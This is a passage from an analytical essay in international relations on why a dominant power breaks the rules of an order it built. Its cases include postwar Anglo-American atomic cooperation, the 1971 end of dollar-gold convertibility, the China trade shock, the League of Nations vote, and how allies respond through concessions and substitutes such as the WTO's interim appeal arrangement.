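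The administration stopped cooperating before Congress acted, though Congress often gets the blame. According to a State Department history by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, talks on a new agreement broke down in April 1946. American officials argued that they would have to register it with the United Nations, which might upset negotiations there on international control of atomic energy. They also thought Britain was too exposed to attack to be a safe place for plutonium reactors. Truman then told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the November statement covered only basic science, not plant design.

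Congress wrote the refusal into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. The Act barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable safeguards existed against military uses. It also allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data.

Congress voted without having seen the Quebec Agreement. The International Churchill Society (2013) dates its discovery to 1947. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) support this, since in February of that year Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, was still discussing what to do if it became necessary to tell the congressional committees. (Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who signed the minutes, was a Soviet spy.)

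Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the agreement. His claim is hard to reconcile with what they did once they knew about it. The agreement gave Britain a say over American use of the bomb, and under a later arrangement Britain also received half the uranium shipped from the Belgian Congo while the American programme ran short. In December 1947 Robert Lovett reported, in the telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, that Congress's atomic energy committee was "entirely sympathetic" to the administration's plan for new talks, which aimed in part to end the British say over the bomb. Earlier disclosure might have softened the Act, but it probably would not have preserved the partnership.

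The new talks followed Voeten's logic closely. British negotiators arrived with orders not to give up a pound of their uranium, but in January 1948 they agreed to let the United States have all Congolese production for two years and to run down a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. They also gave up the right of consent. In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine limited areas, from which Lovett (1948) told the committee "we stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

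The United States had not needed to walk out, and could not easily have done so, because it could not mine enough uranium at home and depended on imports. Attlee had complained in 1946 that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they gained, but far less where Britain would gain. The compliance threshold would predict this pattern, since American engineers could design plants without British help.

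Fear of spies also mattered. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while McMahon's bill was before Congress, and legislators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". But Truman already knew about the ring when he signed the statement on cooperation in November 1945, so the scandal helps explain why the Act was so strict more than why the administration was unwilling to share.

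The monopoly can't explain everything either. It ended with the Soviet test of August 1949, and Britain then pressed for complete collaboration. American officials were still debating this when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed in early 1950 to having passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The talks collapsed. The monopoly was probably the main factor before 1949, and espionage the main factor in 1950.

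An essay from Hillsdale College treats the refusal to share as one sign that Washington no longer saw Britain as a partner in leading the world. Britain's economy was in serious trouble after the war, and the country had much less to offer than in 1941.

Britain responded by building its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a secret meeting in January 1947 that the country "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". But the first British test, in October 1952, did not restore cooperation. The United States was still far ahead and exploded a thermonuclear device a month later.

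The change came after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Americans began to fear that Soviet missiles were better than theirs, and the United States had more need of help. Dwight Eisenhower promised closer collaboration later that month, shortly before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, so British weapons did not trigger the change. They did determine who benefited from it, because in 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and Britain was the only one that had. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, twelve years after the Act.

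### The Bush administration, 2001–2003

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the Bush administration's clearest case of a rule that the United States no longer needed. The 1972 treaty limited both superpowers' missile defences when the Soviet Union could answer any American system with more missiles. By 2001 Russia was too poor for an arms race. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads.

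At the time, then, leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do the United States almost no harm. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and said Russia had built them because the United States had left the treaty. He had reasons to shift the blame, but if he was even partly right, the reaction took sixteen years, and few governments give much weight to consequences that far away.

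The International Criminal Court fits less well, because the United States had never accepted its rules. Bill Clinton signed the court's treaty on the last day of 2000 without recommending ratification, and in May 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would not join. Jervis argues that the dominant power objects because its soldiers do the most difficult fighting abroad and would be the obvious targets for prosecution. This is partly convincing, but China and India, which were not policing the world, also stayed out.

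In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because American peacekeepers might face the International Criminal Court. The Security Council then asked the court to bring no cases for a year against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. The United States had wanted lasting immunity but got a temporary exemption, which the Council renewed once. In 2004 the United States dropped its request for another renewal because it lacked the votes. Other Council members had made concessions to save the peacekeeping missions, much as Voeten's model would suggest, but those concessions were limited.

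The dispute over Iraq began the same way. Bush made clear in the autumn of 2002 that he was prepared to act without the Council, and in November its members voted 15–0 to send weapons inspectors back with stronger powers. The resolution did not authorise an invasion. In March 2003 the United States and its allies gave up seeking a second resolution and invaded without one.

Doubt about American resolve does not explain that breakdown well, since the troops were already in Kuwait. Several members may have preferred a war without their approval to one with it, because approval would have helped establish preventive war as a legitimate practice. The numerical example above leaves out this preference, since it assumes that members care only about the policy and not about who endorsed it.

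American strength made these steps feasible, but the change of president and the attacks of September 2001 explain their timing better. The American advantage had been almost as large in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. The quarrel over the bombing left lasting scars in Moscow, according to von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte's *Introduction* to a history of the Council. Bush had also campaigned for missile defences before the attacks.

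### Institutions built at the peak

The strongest evidence against this route is what the United States did when its lead was greatest. In 1945 it produced roughly half of the world's industrial output, and it was busy founding institutions. In 1946 it even proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international agency and then scrap its own bombs. (The order mattered: the United States would have kept its arsenal until the agency was working, which was one reason for Soviet suspicion.)

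The American record in the 1990s was more mixed. The United States helped found the World Trade Organization, joined the ban on chemical weapons and sponsored UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. But it stayed out of the 1997 ban on landmines and voted against the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in 1998, and the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. All three would have restricted American forces.

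The difference may depend on whether the leader's advantage replaces what its partners provide. Military power cannot make other countries open their markets or enforce patents for decades, so the United States needed rules that they would accept. But it could build missile defences and design reactors alone. In Iraq, the United States could defeat the army without a mandate, but within two months it returned to the Security Council to seek recognition of the occupation and help with reconstruction. The chemical weapons ban also fits this explanation, since the United States had already decided to destroy its own stocks and needed other countries to give up theirs.

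The leader's expectations may also matter. Ikenberry's argument that a leader makes rules to prolong its influence applies to one that expects to decline. A leader that expects its advantage to last or grow has less reason to take on the burden of rules now. Ikenberry complained, in a passage Cooley and colleagues quote, that the Bush administration was trying to build an order on "momentary power advantages".

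American opinion in 1946 divided along similar lines. According to Brown, those who believed the United States alone held the secret of the bomb wanted to protect its advantage whatever the consequences. Those who knew there was no scientific secret, only engineering that others would eventually master, thought effective international control would be safer.

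## When the order pays less, or pays the wrong groups at home

A dominant power's compliance threshold rises when it gets less out of keeping the rules, just as it does when it needs its partners less. In the running example, payoffs of 10 for keeping the rule, 14 for breaking it and 6 afterwards give a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the leader now has to spend 2 more per period on running the order until it breaks the rule. Keeping the rule then earns it only 8, and the threshold rises to (14 − 8) ÷ (14 − 6), or 0.75. A leader that values each year at 0.9 of the year before will now keep the rule only if its partners can react within 2.7 years, down from 6.6.

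Neither becoming poorer nor becoming richer has this effect by itself, because a change that affects all three payoffs equally leaves the threshold at 0.5. Decline gives a leader a reason to break a rule only if breaking it would save some of what the leader is losing.

### Gilpin on the costs of leadership

The classic account of why leadership becomes more expensive is "Equilibrium and Decline," a chapter of Robert Gilpin's 1981 book *War and Change in World Politics*. Gilpin assumes that a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. After that, the cost of maintaining the status quo tends to rise faster than the state's ability to pay for it.

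Gilpin divides a country's income into protection, consumption and investment. Protection becomes more expensive as rivals grow and acquire the leader's military techniques, while allies leave the leader to pay for the common defence. The leader's own population also gets used to consuming more. This usually leaves less for investment, which slows growth and makes later costs harder to meet. Other countries also copy the technology that gave the leader its advantage.

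A leader in this position can cut its costs by dropping commitments, making concessions to a rival or, at the extreme, fighting the rival while it can still win. It can also raise more money from its own taxpayers or from other states. *Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order* (Stokes, 2018) describes Gilpin's leader as coercive, providing public goods but making free-riders help pay for them. A declining leader might therefore rewrite the rules to make its partners pay more, even if it still favored the order as a whole.

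Stokes doubts that the United States had reached this point. He argues that it still gained more from the order than it lost, partly because of the dollar, which was on one side of 88 percent of foreign exchange trades in 2016, compared with 4 percent for the Chinese renminbi. Allies that rely on American protection also have a reason to go along with American economic policy. This is good evidence that the United States was still well placed, but weaker evidence that it needed to keep the order's rules, because the dollar had held its position after Washington broke the main rule attached to the currency in 1971.

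### Gaining less than a rival

A leader may also turn against an order that still pays, because it pays a rival more. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is what an arrangement is worth to a state, *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between the two. Suppose the leader gains 6, its partner gains 4 and *k* is 1. The arrangement is worth 8 to the leader. If the partner's gain rises to 10, the arrangement is worth only 2. If *k* then rises to 2, it is worth −2, and the leader would prefer no arrangement even though its own gain is still 6.

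In Grieco's account, states care more about gaps in gains when they deal with rivals than with allies. Two replies from 1991 narrow the argument further. Duncan Snidal pointed out that in a world of many countries, a leader that gives up trade with one of them falls behind all the others that keep trading. Robert Powell argued that a gap in gains matters only if the partner could use its gains to threaten the leader with force. The relative-gains argument can therefore explain American restrictions on trade with China far better than it can explain tariffs on Canada.

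### August 1971

The best-documented case of a dominant power abandoning a rule that had become expensive is the American decision to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Under the system that 44 countries agreed to at Bretton Woods in 1944, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to give foreign governments and central banks an ounce of gold for every $35 they presented. The promise looked safe at first because the United States held about three-quarters of the world's official gold (Ghizoni, *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*).

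Other countries needed dollars as reserves, and they got them because the United States paid out more abroad than it took in. The economist Robert Triffin described the dilemma in 1959. Ending these payments deficits would leave the world short of reserves, but continuing them would eventually leave foreigners holding more dollars than American gold could cover.

As Triffin had feared, foreign dollar claims outgrew the US gold stock. *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (Truman 2017) reports that the United States had $17.8 billion of gold at the end of 1960, while foreigners held $17.4 billion in short-term dollar assets. By the end of 1968 the gold stock had fallen to $10.9 billion. Only foreign official holders could demand gold, and their direct claims rose from $16.0 billion at the end of 1969 to $23.8 billion a year later. *The Nixon Shock after Forty Years*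 (Irwin 2012) gives a larger total for foreign dollar holdings of nearly $50 billion, against about $10 billion of gold.

The US promise to exchange dollars for gold survived through the 1960s partly because allies chose not to test it. In 1967, for example, the head of West Germany's central bank pledged not to convert the bank's dollars into gold.

The United States could have defended the promise by raising interest rates and slowing its economy. Frieden (2024) points out in *The Political Economy of International Monetary Arrangements* that the payments deficit was only $3.8 billion in 1970, less than 0.4 percent of national income. But Richard Nixon faced re-election in 1972 and blamed tight money for his narrow defeat in 1960. He could also try to persuade other countries to raise the value of their currencies, which would make American goods cheaper abroad. Japan in particular refused,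 because it had kept the same exchange rate since 1949 and had relied on exports for growth.

On 6 August 1971 a congressional subcommittee reported that the dollar was overvalued. Traders sold dollars heavily the following week, and foreign central banks bought $3.7 billion to hold their exchange rates. Nixon took his economic advisers to Camp David that weekend without telling the State Department. On Sunday 15 August he announced that the United States would stop converting dollars into gold, freeze wages and prices for 90 days and charge an extra 10 percent on imports.

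John Connally, the treasury secretary, wanted the import surcharge to put pressure on other governments to revalue their currencies, because closing the gold window might not be enough. Nixon had worried that ending convertibility would damage him politically, according to the Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods*, and Connally included the surcharge partly to make the package easier to sell at home. In a Harris poll, 71 percent of Americans approved of the surcharge.

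The surcharge was nominally 10 percent but averaged only 4.8 percent across all imports. It did not apply to duty-free goods or goods under quotas, so it covered only 52 percent of imports, and some tariffs could not legally rise by the full 10 points. Irwin compared imports of taxed and duty-free goods to estimate its effect, but dock strikes disrupted trade in the same months. His most plausible estimates, for Canada and Japan, suggest that imports of the taxed goods fell by about 2 percent, but they are not statistically significant.

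The bargaining took four months. Connally asked for large increases in the value of the yen and the mark, then steadily reduced his demands.

| Currency | Connally's opening demand | His later demand | Request on 17 December | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 24% | 20% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| West German mark | 18% | 15% | 14% | 13.57% |

The surcharge gave the United States much more leverage over some countries than others. It fell on 30 percent of Japan's exports but only 9 percent of West Germany's and 4 percent of France's. Within days the head of Japan's Chamber of Commerce said he would rather have a stronger yen than a lasting surcharge. France could hold out, and it won a concession that Nixon had sworn not to make, an increase in the official price of gold from $35 to $38 an ounce. West Germany would not settle until France did.

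The threat of retaliation also had some effect. Denmark introduced its own 10 percent surcharge in October, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve showed Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a list of measures that other trading partners were planning. Kissinger pressed Nixon to settle. Nixon removed the surcharge on 20 December, two days after the countries signed the Smithsonian Agreement on new exchange rates. By then the United States had mostly dropped its demands for lower trade barriers and higher allied defence spending. Japan's finance minister later revealed that he had permission to raise the yen's value by up to 20 percent, so the Americans could probably have got a larger increase.

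The new exchange rates collapsed within fifteen months, and the major currencies began to float in March 1973. The United States never restored the link to gold.

Historians and economists disagree about how much choice Nixon had. Truman writes that the United States "was not forced" to close the gold window in August, and calls the closure a defensive step that protected a plan to stimulate the economy. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, gives more weight to foreign central banks, which were unwilling to support the dollar any further. Frieden argues that the system had inherent weaknesses and that American domestic politics ended it. Joanne Gowa, in *Closing the Gold Window*, also stresses domestic causes, including the priority Nixon's officials gave to American freedom of action.

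These accounts are compatible. The recovery of Europe and Japan had made the promise harder to keep, and the coming election made Nixon unwilling to do what keeping it required. A more patient president might have kept it a little longer, but dollar claims were growing so fast that he would probably have had to renegotiate it.

The partners did not abandon the dollar afterwards, since no other currency could easily replace it. By one IMF estimate, dollars still made up 76 percent of the world's foreign exchange reserves at the end of 1971. The United States no longer had to convert dollars into gold, but it kept most of the privilege of issuing the main reserve currency. In the terms of the running example, keeping the rule had become less valuable, and breaking it hurt the United States less than a believer in the bargain would have expected.

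### Britain in 1931 and 1932

Britain, the previous leader of the world's monetary system, had less choice when it left the gold standard. In the summer of 1931, a banking panic spread from Austria and Germany to London. The Bank of England borrowed from New York and Paris, but holders of pounds kept selling, and on 21 September Britain suspended the exchange of pounds for gold. A Cato Institute article ranks that departure alongside Nixon's in the history of the monetary system.

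Britain abandoned free trade a few months later, for a different reason. By then the pound had fallen by about 30 percent against the dollar, which already protected British manufacturers from imports. But many Conservatives had wanted a general tariff since 1903, and the election of October 1931 gave their party a huge majority in Parliament. The Import Duties Act of 1932 set a general tariff of 10 percent, with exemptions for the Empire.

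Decline alone does not explain when Britain gave up free trade. Krasner (1976) argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that open trade depends on a leading power, but by his own count this theory fully explained only three of the six historical periods he examined. Britain kept its markets open for decades after the United States and Germany caught up, because banks, investors and institutions had grown up around free trade and defended it.

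### When the gains go to the wrong groups

Those groups matter because a government does not count every citizen's gains equally. We can show this in the running example by dividing the leader's payoffs between industries that export to the partner and industries that compete with the partner's goods at home.

| Whose payoffs | Keeping the rule | Period of the breach | Each later period | Compliance threshold |
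|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting industries | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Import-competing industries | 2 | 6 | 5 | Above 1 |
| The whole country | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.50 |
| A government that counts import-competing industries twice | 12 | 20 | 11 | 0.89 |

Exporters always want to keep the rule, while import-competing industries always want to break it. Under most conditions, the country as a whole gains from keeping it. But if a new government gives import-competing industries double weight, perhaps because they are concentrated in states it needs to win, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.89 with no change in the order or in the country's power.

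A new government may also care less about the future. Suppose partners need five years to react. A government that values each year at 0.9 of the year before gives that date a weight of 0.59, which is above the country's threshold of 0.5, so it keeps the rule. If it values each year at only 0.8 of the year before, the weight falls to 0.33 and it breaks the rule.

### Chinese imports, jobs and votes

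Economists have studied in unusual detail how American trade policy hurt places that competed with Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Towns that made furniture or toys faced much more Chinese competition than towns that made aircraft. To measure each zone's exposure, they divided the growth in Chinese imports in each industry among the zones in proportion to how many of that industry's American workers each had. They then added up each zone's shares and divided the total by its number of workers.

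Imports can also rise because American demand is booming, which would hide some of the damage. The three economists therefore used only the part of import growth they could predict from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. If Chinese exports of an industry's goods grew everywhere at once, the cause was more likely in China.

Between 1990 and 2007, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Researchers attributed about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. Areas more exposed to these imports also had higher unemployment and lower wages. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between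 1999 and 2011, including losses among suppliers and local businesses.

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi applied the same method to elections from 2000 to 2016. They found that exposed areas moved towards Republican presidential candidates and became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Exposed areas with white majorities tended to replace moderate Democrats with conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority areas tended to replace them with liberal Democrats. In an earlier note, they estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. But Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so many other modest influences could also have changed the result.

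Later work has qualified the findings on jobs more than overturned them. The method compares places more exposed to Chinese imports with places less exposed, so it cannot directly measure total job losses nationwide. It also misses gains that reach every place, such as cheaper goods. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu calculated in 2019 that jobs from growing American exports largely offset the losses from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed the same year that studies of this kind understate their margins of error, because distant towns with the same industries suffer the same shocks.

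Using confidential census records, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *China Shock Revisited* (2024) that about 40 percent of the measured loss of manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that had switched to other activities, such as research or wholesaling. Educated cities gained many service jobs this way, but much of the Midwest and the South did not. Even if total national losses were small, they were concentrated in places with few alternatives.

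The link to votes is less certain. Diana Mutz, a political scientist, interviewed the same voters in 2012 and 2016 and found that changes in their personal finances hardly predicted a move to Trump. Worries about the standing of their group and their country predicted it much better. Stephen Morgan, a sociologist, reanalysed her data and argued that the data could not separate economic motives from concerns about status. Mutz's result is compatible with the work on commuting zones, since people can vote in response to what has happened to their town even if they haven't lost a job themselves.

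A government may gain politically from breaking trade rules even if this brings back no jobs. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson, found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not measurably raised employment in the industries they protected, and that foreign retaliation had reduced farm employment. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. A calculation of economic payoffs alone would leave out this political gain, which could tempt a government to break even a rule that benefits its own supporters.

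### The Senate and the League of Nations

A leader's domestic politics can also defeat a bargain before it begins. In 1919 the United States had the world's largest economy, and Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to design the League of Nations, whose members would promise to protect each other's territory. Wilson needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve US membership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Midterm Elections Are Eight Months Away*, he had asked voters in October 1918 to return a Democratic Congress if they wanted him to keep speaking for them abroad. They gave both houses to the Republicans.

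Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who now led the Senate's foreign relations committee, proposed joining the League with reservations. Under the most important one, the United States would have no duty to defend another member unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson thought this would destroy the League's central promise and told Democrats to vote against it. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with the reservations, by 55 votes to 39, and without them, by 53 to 38.

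When the Senate voted again in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, leaving it seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The opponents included 23 Democrats, most of them following Wilson's wishes, and 12 Republicans, most of whom wanted no League at all. If seven of those Democrats had changed sides, the United States could have ratified the treaty. Lord Grey, a former British foreign secretary, had already suggested publicly that Britain could accept the reservations.

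A clear majority of senators was willing to join the League on some terms, but the Constitution required a two-thirds vote, and the president and his opponents would not accept the same text. Neither decline nor growing advantage explains the treaty's defeat well. American power had not changed since the signing, and the League had not yet imposed any burden on the United States. The defeat also hurt France, which had accepted milder terms for Germany in return for American and British promises of protection. The Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one depended on it.

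### What American voters say they want

Most polling suggests that most American voters have not turned against the order, so the withdrawals since 2017 need further explanation. In a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026), 60 percent of Americans wanted their country to take an active part in world affairs, 81 percent were committed to defending allies, and 74 percent wanted to maintain or increase the commitment to NATO. Bruce Jentleson's *Why 'America First' Has Prevailed* reports that 79 percent in the same survey said trade was good for the American economy. Support for an active role has stayed above half since the Council first asked in 1974.

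The trend doesn't show a growing demand for withdrawal either. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that support was close to its record high between 2018 and 2020, while Trump was in office, and fell to 56 percent in 2024 under Biden, near the record low. The Reagan Institute (2026) polled 1,555 adults in May and June 2026 and again found that most wanted the United States to be engaged and to lead.

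But people who want an active foreign policy may not want one that follows rules. A voter could see tariffs, or the seizure of Venezuela's president, as active foreign policy. *On Foreign Policy, Americans See Chaos and Want Engagement that Serves US Interests* (Sagatelova and Guha, March 2026) reported on focus groups whose members valued alliances and American leadership but also wanted allies to do more and thought the country had neglected its own problems. The 1971 import surcharge was popular with the same public that supported NATO.

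Opinion also differs sharply by party. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other Countries* (2026), 70 percent of Republicans and 24 percent of Democrats said the United States considers other countries' interests at least a fair amount. A president who answers mainly to one party can therefore ignore a good deal of national opinion. Few people choose a president based on treaties, and a candidate who wins on prices or immigration also brings their foreign policy into office.

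Jentleson suggests another reason for the success of Trump's "America First" slogan. Americans once felt apart from the world and later felt dominant over it, and the slogan seems to promise both. This is plausible but hard to test. Voters sometimes object to particular methods. *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that 85 percent opposed using force to take Greenland. The polls suggest that voters allowed the administration to break with the order more than they demanded that it do so.

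### Which explanation fits the American record

Decline, domestic politics and growing advantage can all raise the compliance threshold or lower the weight a dominant power gives to the future. They lead to different expectations about when it will turn against its own rules, which rules it will reject, and what will happen when another party wins an election.

| Explanation | Timing | Likely targets | After a change of party |
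|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Gradual, or in a crisis once costs have built up | Costly obligations, rising rivals, allies that pay too little | Policy continues |
| Domestic politics | Soon after a new coalition takes power, or before an election | Rules that hurt or offend the government's supporters | Policy reverses |
| Growing advantage | After the leader pulls ahead or loses a rival | Rules against things it can do alone, and partners that cannot leave | Policy continues |

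Domestic politics explains the timing best. The sharpest changes came in the months after Trump's two inaugurations, and American power did not shift suddenly on either date. At market exchange rates, the American share of world output rose from roughly 21 percent in 2011 to 26 percent in 2024, though it fell when adjusted for price differences between countries. China gained on the United States by either measure, but it had been doing so for decades, and there was no crisis in January 2025 like the run on the dollar in 1971.

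The choice of targets gives each explanation some support. Decline explains the pressure on China and the demand that allies spend more on defence, but not the special tariffs on Brazil or the exits from dozens of inexpensive bodies, many of which worked on issues that divide the American parties. The two-rate tariff offers to Vietnam and India look more like the actions of a leading power that its partners can't easily do without. The United States can lose ground to China while gaining leverage over countries that depend on the American market.

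Policy reversals after elections are the clearest way to tell the explanations apart, because the country's power changes little when a president leaves office. Biden reversed Trump's main withdrawals from international agreements and bodies, and Trump later withdrew again. But Biden kept the steel tariffs, the higher tariffs on China and the block on appointing WTO judges. Stokes predicted in 2018 that American elites would "snap back" to the old order after Trump, which proved right for many institutions but not for trade.

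Concern about China's growth is a simpler explanation than domestic politics for much of what the two parties agree on in trade. Domestic politics could also explain the continuity, since both parties compete for industrial voters in Michigan and Pennsylvania, but an explanation that covers both reversal and continuity is hard to disprove. Obama vetoed a WTO judge in 2016, before Trump took office, which also suggests a grievance that did not depend on one coalition.

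Domestic politics therefore fits the American record best overall, especially the exits from UN bodies and the scale of the break in 2025. Decline relative to China probably explains why the United States did not return to the old trading rules under Biden. Growing advantage explains timing least, but it helps explain why the Trump administration could press so many partners at once.

The difference between Nixon's surcharge and the recent tariffs supports this reading. Irwin's *The Nixon Shock and the Trading System* stresses that the 1971 surcharge was meant to change exchange rates, not to protect American industry, so Nixon could drop it once he had a deal. A tariff that rewards a domestic constituency is harder to bargain away, because the constituency wants the tariff itself.

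The next strong test of whether domestic politics is the main cause will come if a Democrat becomes president in January 2029. If it is, we would expect the United States to rejoin many of the bodies it left in 2026. A change in control of Congress would be a weaker test, since the president makes most of these decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that divided government would alter foreign policy far less than many people think. Even a president who wanted to return might be unable to rejoin one important body, the UN climate convention. If rejoining requires a new Senate vote, 34 senators could keep the United States out, as a minority of senators did with the League of Nations.

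## How other states respond, and whether war becomes likelier

Other governments can't wait until 2029 to learn whether the United States will return to the organizations it has left. They can make concessions to keep it cooperating, defend the rules without it, replace what it used to supply, or build up their own armed forces. Many American allies have done several of these at once.

### Concessions

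Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, estimate that states carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave an international organisation. Often the threat is enough. After Trump threatened in 2018 to leave NATO, other members moved faster towards spending 2 percent of national income on defence, and the United States stayed. (They had agreed on that target in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, so they had other reasons to hurry.)

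In the first year of Trump's second term, Canada and Brazil took different views of the chances of keeping the United States involved. According to Brookings, Canada used its leadership of the G7 to try to keep Washington tied to the multilateral order. Brazil, which hosted the G20, the BRICS group of emerging powers and the UN climate conference in turn, promoted a more inclusive order instead.

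Concessions may not bring a lasting settlement. The European Union and Japan accepted trade deals on American terms in 2025, yet both were among the 14 economies that faced new tariff proposals in November 2026. Those proposals may only restore rates that the Supreme Court had struck down, in which case the deals still hold. Even so, a partner that has conceded once cannot stop the leader from asking again.

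### Why satisfied allies resist

An ally that likes the existing order has a reason to obstruct a leader trying to change it. Cooley and colleagues argue that the harder a state works to preserve one part of the status quo, the more change it may accept in another. For example, an ally content with American military superiority may start to want less of it once Washington uses it against rules the ally values.

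They add that the European opponents of the Iraq war also wanted Washington to keep consulting them as partners, which gave them no reason to weaken the United States.

Greenland was a harder case, because the United States was threatening an ally's territory. In January 2026, several European countries sent small numbers of troops to the island in support of Denmark. Trump threatened eight NATO members with tariffs over the deployments, then withdrew the threat within days. The eight were defending one of the order's oldest rules, the ban on taking territory by force, against the state that leads their alliance. The troops could not have stopped an American landing, but they made it harder for the United States to present one as a dispute with Denmark alone.

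### Replacing what the leader supplied

Cooley and colleagues describe an international order as a collection of goods, including security, market access, loans and status. A state with an inadequate supply of one of these goods can ask its current supplier for new terms, produce more itself, or turn to another supplier. They call this international goods substitution. A state that builds up its own forces is doing this, because it is replacing protection it no longer trusts.

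Substitution doesn't require the leader to be in decline. Some states start substituting early because they expect a weakening leader to cut back. Others start because they dislike the new form of what the leader offers, even if the leader is offering more. In the decoupling model of Clayton and colleagues, states also substitute because having a good alternative makes them harder to coerce.

Other states can end a leader's dominance without going to war or trying to match its military power. If they have substitutes for what the leader provides, they only have to stop relying on it, and some may do so out of indifference rather than hostility.

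### An appeals court without the United States

Trade lawyers found a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body in less than five months. WTO rules already let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In April 2020 a group of members used this provision to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). *Reassessing the MPIA* (Grespan, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail. Participants make a non-binding political commitment to sign a legally binding arbitration agreement in each dispute they have with one another. The loser can appeal to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten and must accept their award.

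The arbitration arrangement began with 47 WTO members. Cambodia became the 62nd in September 2026, bringing the group's share of world trade to 60.4 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The count slightly overstates the group's breadth, because the European Union and its 27 member states make up 28 of the 62. China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil take part, but the United States and India do not.

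Arbitrators have heard only two appeals under the arrangement and one under a similar agreement, and the European Union was a main party in all three. Grespan, who advises the EU's mission to the WTO, reports that every award arrived within the 90-day limit and that the losers disliked the results but still supported the system. The WTO's director-general argues that the number of appeals is the wrong test, since participants have also stopped blocking rulings by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear cases. That argument is reasonable, and several disputes between participants ended without an appeal. But three cases are too few to show how the system would cope with a ruling that a large economy badly wanted to ignore.

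The arrangement also addresses two American complaints about the old court. Arbitrators have 90 days to rule, which they can extend only if both sides agree, and they must decide only what is needed to resolve the dispute. Any WTO member can join, but the United States has stayed out, and it rejected similar reforms in 2019.

Brazil belongs to the arrangement but cannot use it in its dispute over American tariffs. The members still apply the old rule among themselves but cannot apply it to the country that broke it. They say they want the original system back. In *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (March 2026), published by Global Affairs Canada, their ministers called for dispute settlement that is open to every WTO member.

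States that defend an order without its leader may have to bend the rules themselves. In March 2026, 66 WTO members with about 70 percent of world trade adopted a plan to apply a new digital trade agreement among themselves, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). Several attempts to add the agreement to the WTO's own rules had failed because that requires consensus. The agreement takes effect once 45 members ratify it. By July, the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan were questioning its status at the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Brazil and Pakistan belong to the interim appeal arrangement, so the objection did not come only from governments that want a weaker WTO.

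### The Pacific trade pact

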